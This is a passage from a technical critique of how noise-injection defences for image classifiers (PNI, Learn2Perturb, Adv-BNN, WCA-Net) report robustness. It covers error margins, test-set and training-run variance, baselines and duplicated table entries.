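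Before a long attack, the tester can run a quick check by computing the average gradient twice, with separate sets of draws, and taking the cosine between the two averages. The square root of that cosine estimates the fraction of the attainable fall in margin that a single L2 step achieves. In the earlier example, the gradients from two single draws have a cosine of 0.10, and the attack achieves 32% of the fall. A cosine of 0.9 would mean about 95%. The check measures only the error from the defence's noise at one image, so if the loss is bumpy, the tester may still need to average over nearby inputs.

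The tester needs to choose the number of draws at prediction separately. If the tester classifies each finished adversarial image on 100 new draws and records how many classifications are correct, those counts are enough to estimate average accuracy, vote accuracy and survival over several tries.

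## What the reported error margins and baselines leave out

Rakin and colleagues report that a ResNet-20 with PNI keeps 45.94 ± 0.11% accuracy under PGD-7, where the margin is the standard deviation of five trials. Plain adversarial training scored 39.14 ± 0.05%. The margins are small compared with the gap between the scores, but they cover only variation from the random draws. Other factors could also have changed the scores.

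### Draws, test images and training runs

If a tester repeats the evaluation, the score changes a little, because the attack and the prediction use new draws. It would also change on a different set of 10,000 test images. And if someone trained the network again, with new starting weights and the training images in a different order, the result would be a different network with its own score. If these effects are independent, their variances add up:

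$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma_{\text{training}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{images}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{draws}}^2}{k}$$

Here k is the number of evaluations that the tester averages. Running more of them shrinks only the last term.

Rakin and colleagues ran five trials because PNI and PGD are both random, and their tables suggest that all five used the same trained network. The tables include an error margin for plain adversarial training under PGD but none on clean images or under FGSM, where nothing is random. Five separately trained networks would almost certainly have differed on clean images as well. The results for undefended and adversarially trained networks in the Learn2Perturb paper follow the same pattern, and the WCA-Net paper gives no margins in its results tables.

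The contribution of the test images is easy to estimate. For a network with accuracy a on n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005$$

or 0.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy. A network that scores 50% on one test set could easily score 49% or 51% on another of the same size. This is more than four times PNI's margin of 0.11.

Suppose that a network is tested on 10,000 images. It always classifies 40% of them correctly, always gets another 40% wrong, and is right half the time on the remaining 20%. If the noise is drawn separately for each image, accuracy varies between repeated evaluations with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. The choice of images contributes another 0.45 points, for a combined standard deviation of 0.5. Repeated evaluations don't measure the 0.45 because they use the same images. A tester who ran five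 evaluations and treated the 50,000 classifications as 50,000 separate images would get a standard error of 0.22 points, which is much too small.

Five trials also give only a rough estimate of the variation between draws. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the reported one.

The margins still help predict the result of evaluating the same network again. In the 2018 preprint, Rakin and colleagues gave the average C&W distance for the widest ResNet-20 with PNI as 1.97, the same as for plain adversarial training. The CVPR version gives 1.95 ± 0.02, a change of the size the margin would lead us to expect.

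### Comparing two networks on the same images

Two networks tested on the same images tend to find the same ones difficult. This makes the difference between their scores more reliable than either score alone. Let b be the number of images that only the first network classifies correctly, and c the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

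$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, don't add to the error.

PNI's smallest gain under PGD-7 was 1.4 points, on ResNet-32. Whether test images alone could explain it depends on how often the two networks disagreed:

| Images on which the networks disagree | Standard error of the gain (points) | Gain divided by standard error |
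|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 4.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.55 | 2.6 |
| About 4,900 (unrelated mistakes) | 0.70 | 2.0 |

With 1,000 disagreements, the gain is clearly too large to be an accident of the test set, but if the mistakes are unrelated, it is borderline. Rakin and colleagues publish only the totals, so readers can't tell which row applies. The 6.8-point gain on ResNet-20 is too large to be due to chance even in the worst of these cases, where it is nearly ten standard errors.

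For a noisy network, the tester can score each image by the share of noise draws on which the network classifies it correctly, instead of marking it right or wrong. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the per-image differences, divided by √n. The same method works for scores over repeated tries.

### PNI's gain on seven networks

Rakin and colleagues trained seven networks with PNI and seven without. The gains below are the differences between their published scores.

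| Network | Gain under PGD-7 (points) | Gain on clean images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-32 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-44 | 7.7 | −1.2 |
| ResNet-56 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-20, 1.5× width | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-20, 2× width | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-20, 4× width | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The margins on the PNI scores under PGD are 0.1 to 0.3 points, about a tenth of the spread in the gains. A margin of ±0.1 is therefore far too small an estimate of how much PNI's benefit could differ between ResNet-20 and another network.

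The paper's abstract reports the gains for ResNet-20, which has the largest clean gain of the seven networks and the second-largest robust one. The average clean gain is 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the claim that PNI improves clean accuracy depends heavily on one network. The evidence for the robust gain is stronger. If the seven networks are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the mean gain runs from 2.5 to 6.8 points. This interval covers only the gain under PGD-7, and better statistics can't correct for an attack that is too weak. In the Learn2Perturb paper, PNI's error margin on a ResNet-18 was just ±0.01, which did not indicate how much accuracy a retrained version would lose to the smoothed attack.

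The choice of test images and draws accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance behind the 2.3-point spread. Removing that leaves a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Each gain is the difference between two trained networks, so if variation between training runs caused all the rest, single runs would have a standard deviation of 2.2/√2, or about 1.6 points.

That figure is only a rough guide, because PNI may help some architectures more than others. The gains fall fairly steadily as ResNet-20 gets wider, from 6.8 points to 3.0, which looks like a real effect. Rakin and colleagues conclude in the CVPR version that PNI helps less as networks get larger. But ResNet-44 and the 1.5× network are similar in size (659,000 and 605,000 parameters), and their gains differ by 3 points.

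Depth shows no such pattern. ResNet-32 has a lower PNI score than ResNet-20 and ResNet-44, but a higher baseline than either. An unlucky PNI run and a lucky baseline run would produce this result, but so would some peculiarity of that depth. Retraining the PNI and baseline versions of ResNet-32 a few times would show which explanation is right.

The estimate could also be too low. Seven values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and a 95% interval for the 2.3 points runs from 1.5 to 5.1. If all the networks used the same random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the images), some of the variation between runs might not show up.

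### What repeated training has shown

The papers on trained noise include few direct measurements of how the training seed affects accuracy. When Zheltonozhskii and colleagues trained their own PNI network, it nearly matched the original's accuracy under PGD-7, but its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower, about 19 times the error margin reported for the original. The two groups may have used different settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

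Preble and colleagues' ten-run averages for correlated noise had 95% confidence intervals 1 to 3 points wide. If each run was a separate training and the intervals were calculated in the usual way for a mean, the standard deviation between runs was roughly 0.7 to 2.1 points. The networks were small and trained without adversarial examples, so this range may not apply to PNI or Learn2Perturb.

Some published margins are hard to interpret. Jeddi and colleagues report clean accuracy of 65.76 ± 5.92% for Adv-BNN on a ResNet-20 and 62.95 ± 5.63% on a ResNet-32, but a margin of only ±0.02 on a ResNet-56. They attribute the margins to the randomness of the methods but don't say whether they retrained the networks. If ±5.92 is the spread over training runs, Adv-BNN training is very unreliable on small networks. If it comes from repeated evaluations of one network, some draws of the weights must give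 much lower accuracy than others over the whole test set.

The cost of using a single run is simple to calculate. If single runs have standard deviation s, and a tester trains r networks with each method, the gain has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}$$

If the standard deviation between runs, s, is 1 point, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.4 points with one run of each and 0.6 with five. A 1-point difference between single runs would therefore be weak evidence that one method is better. For example, Eustratiadis and colleagues report 71.4% accuracy under PGD for WCA-Net with ordinary training, 70.4% with training on attacked images and 70.7% with a mixture. They sensibly conclude only that adversarial training brings no consistent benefit.

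Choosing the best result introduces another error. In one comparison table, Jeddi and colleagues list the highest published accuracy for each defence, or their own result if it was higher. The best of five runs of the same defence is on average 1.2 standard deviations above their mean, so defences with more published results have an advantage.

### The repeated entries for Learn2Perturb

In the March 2020 preprint of Learn2Perturb, the main comparison table gives exactly the same PGD result for two defences on three networks:

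| Network | Defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | Adv-BNN | 62.95 ± 5.63% | 50.29 ± 2.70% | 54.62 ± 0.06% |
| ResNet-32 | Learn2Perturb | 84.19 ± 0.06% | 59.94 ± 0.11% | 54.62 ± 0.06% |
| ResNet-44 | Adv-BNN | 76.87 ± 0.24% | 58.55 ± 0.49% | 54.62 ± 0.06% |
| ResNet-44 | Learn2Perturb | 85.61 ± 0.01% | 61.32 ± 0.13% | 54.62 ± 0.06% |
| ResNet-56 | Adv-BNN | 77.20 ± 0.02% | 57.88 ± 0.02% | 54.62 ± 0.06% |
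| ResNet-56 | Learn2Perturb | 84.82 ± 0.04% | 61.53 ± 0.04% | 54.62 ± 0.06% |

Six different networks are very unlikely to have the same mean and margin to two decimal places, especially when their other scores differ so much. Another table in the preprint gives 54.84 ± 0.10% for Learn2Perturb on ResNet-56, with the same clean and FGSM scores as here. The Adv-BNN result for ResNet-32 is also odd because accuracy is 4.3 points higher under PGD than under FGSM. PGD is the stronger attack in every other row of the full table.

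The preprint doesn't explain the repetition, and the numbers alone can't show how it came about. The safest course is to leave these three networks out of any comparison under PGD. On the other five, Learn2Perturb still beats PNI by 5.2 to 8.2 points, with an average of 6.7. Its lead over Adv-BNN on those five varies more, from 0.8 to 25.3 points, and the largest lead comes from a network on which Adv-BNN scored only 28.1%.

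In the abstract of the published CVPR version, Jeddi and colleagues kept their claim of a 4–7% improvement. The preprint's table shows a wider range of improvements under PGD, up to 11.1 points over PNI on ResNet-32, but that maximum depends on one of the repeated entries.

One of these entries also appears in another paper under a different network's name. Jeddi and colleagues included Adv-BNN's ResNet-56 result in their comparison with the state of the art, with 77.20% clean accuracy and 54.62% under PGD. The WCA-Net paper lists 77.2% and 54.6% for Adv-BNN but labels the network VGG-16. The PNI paper reports 79.7% and 45.4% for Adv-BNN on a VGG-16. A reader who consulted only the WCA-Net table would therefore overestimate Adv-BNN's reported robustness on VGG-16 by about 9 points.

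### How the baseline sets the gain

A gain also depends on the baseline used. Learn2Perturb's 56.1% on ResNet-18 is 12.2 points above Jeddi and colleagues' own baseline, but other researchers have reported much higher scores for ResNet-18s without noise. Two of the networks below used TRADES and MART, versions of adversarial training with different loss functions. TRADES penalises differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images, and MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies.

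| ResNet-18 without noise | Clean accuracy | PGD steps | Accuracy under PGD | Learn2Perturb's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Jeddi and colleagues | 85.5% | 7 | 43.9% | 12.2 |
| Adversarial training, Lao and colleagues | – | 20 | 48.2% | 7.9 |
| Adversarial training, Ma and colleagues | 81.8% | 20 | 52.2% | 3.9 |
| MART, listed by Eustratiadis and colleagues | 83.0% | 7, 10 or 20 | 55.5% | 0.6 |
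| TRADES, listed by Eustratiadis and colleagues | 84.9% | 7, 10 or 20 | 56.6% | −0.5 |

The baselines span 12.7 points, which is more than Learn2Perturb gained over its own baseline. Differences between the attacks can't easily explain this spread. More PGD steps normally lower accuracy, yet the two networks attacked with 20 steps did better than the one attacked with seven. Eustratiadis and colleagues don't say how many steps were used against TRADES or MART, but if either faced more than seven, the comparison already favours Learn2Perturb. A trade-off with clean accuracy might explain part of Ma and colleagues' higher score, but hardly that of TRADES, whose clean accuracy is within a point of Jeddi and colleagues' baseline.

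Trained noise may still improve a strong baseline. Testing this would require training the same network with TRADES, once with trained noise and once without, and attacking both versions properly. The papers on PNI, Learn2Perturb and WCA-Net report no such experiment.

Some of Learn2Perturb's comparisons also mix training procedures. The baseline scores for ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 are identical to those in the PNI paper, so Jeddi and colleagues probably copied them. They trained Learn2Perturb for 350 epochs, whereas the training curves in the PNI paper stop at about 160. The difference in schedule alone could have raised or lowered the scores.

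In the PNI paper, the three networks with the lowest baseline scores gained an average of 6.9 points, and the other four gained 3.0. Noise may help weak networks more, but chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because a baseline run that happens to come out 2 points too low makes the gain look 2 points too high. Poorly chosen training settings can also lower the baseline and inflate the gain. When Zimmermann retuned the baseline, Adv-BNN's lead shrank by about 3 points.

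Enlarging the network can also match the gain. With plain adversarial training, a ResNet-20 four times as wide scored 46.1% under PGD-7, slightly more than the 45.9% that PNI achieved at the standard width. The wider network has about 16 times as many parameters, so if PNI's gain is real, PNI needs far fewer parameters for similar accuracy. Rakin and colleagues used the wide network to compare PNI with other defences, and on that network PNI's gain was 3.0 points, less than half the 6.8 points reported in the abstract.
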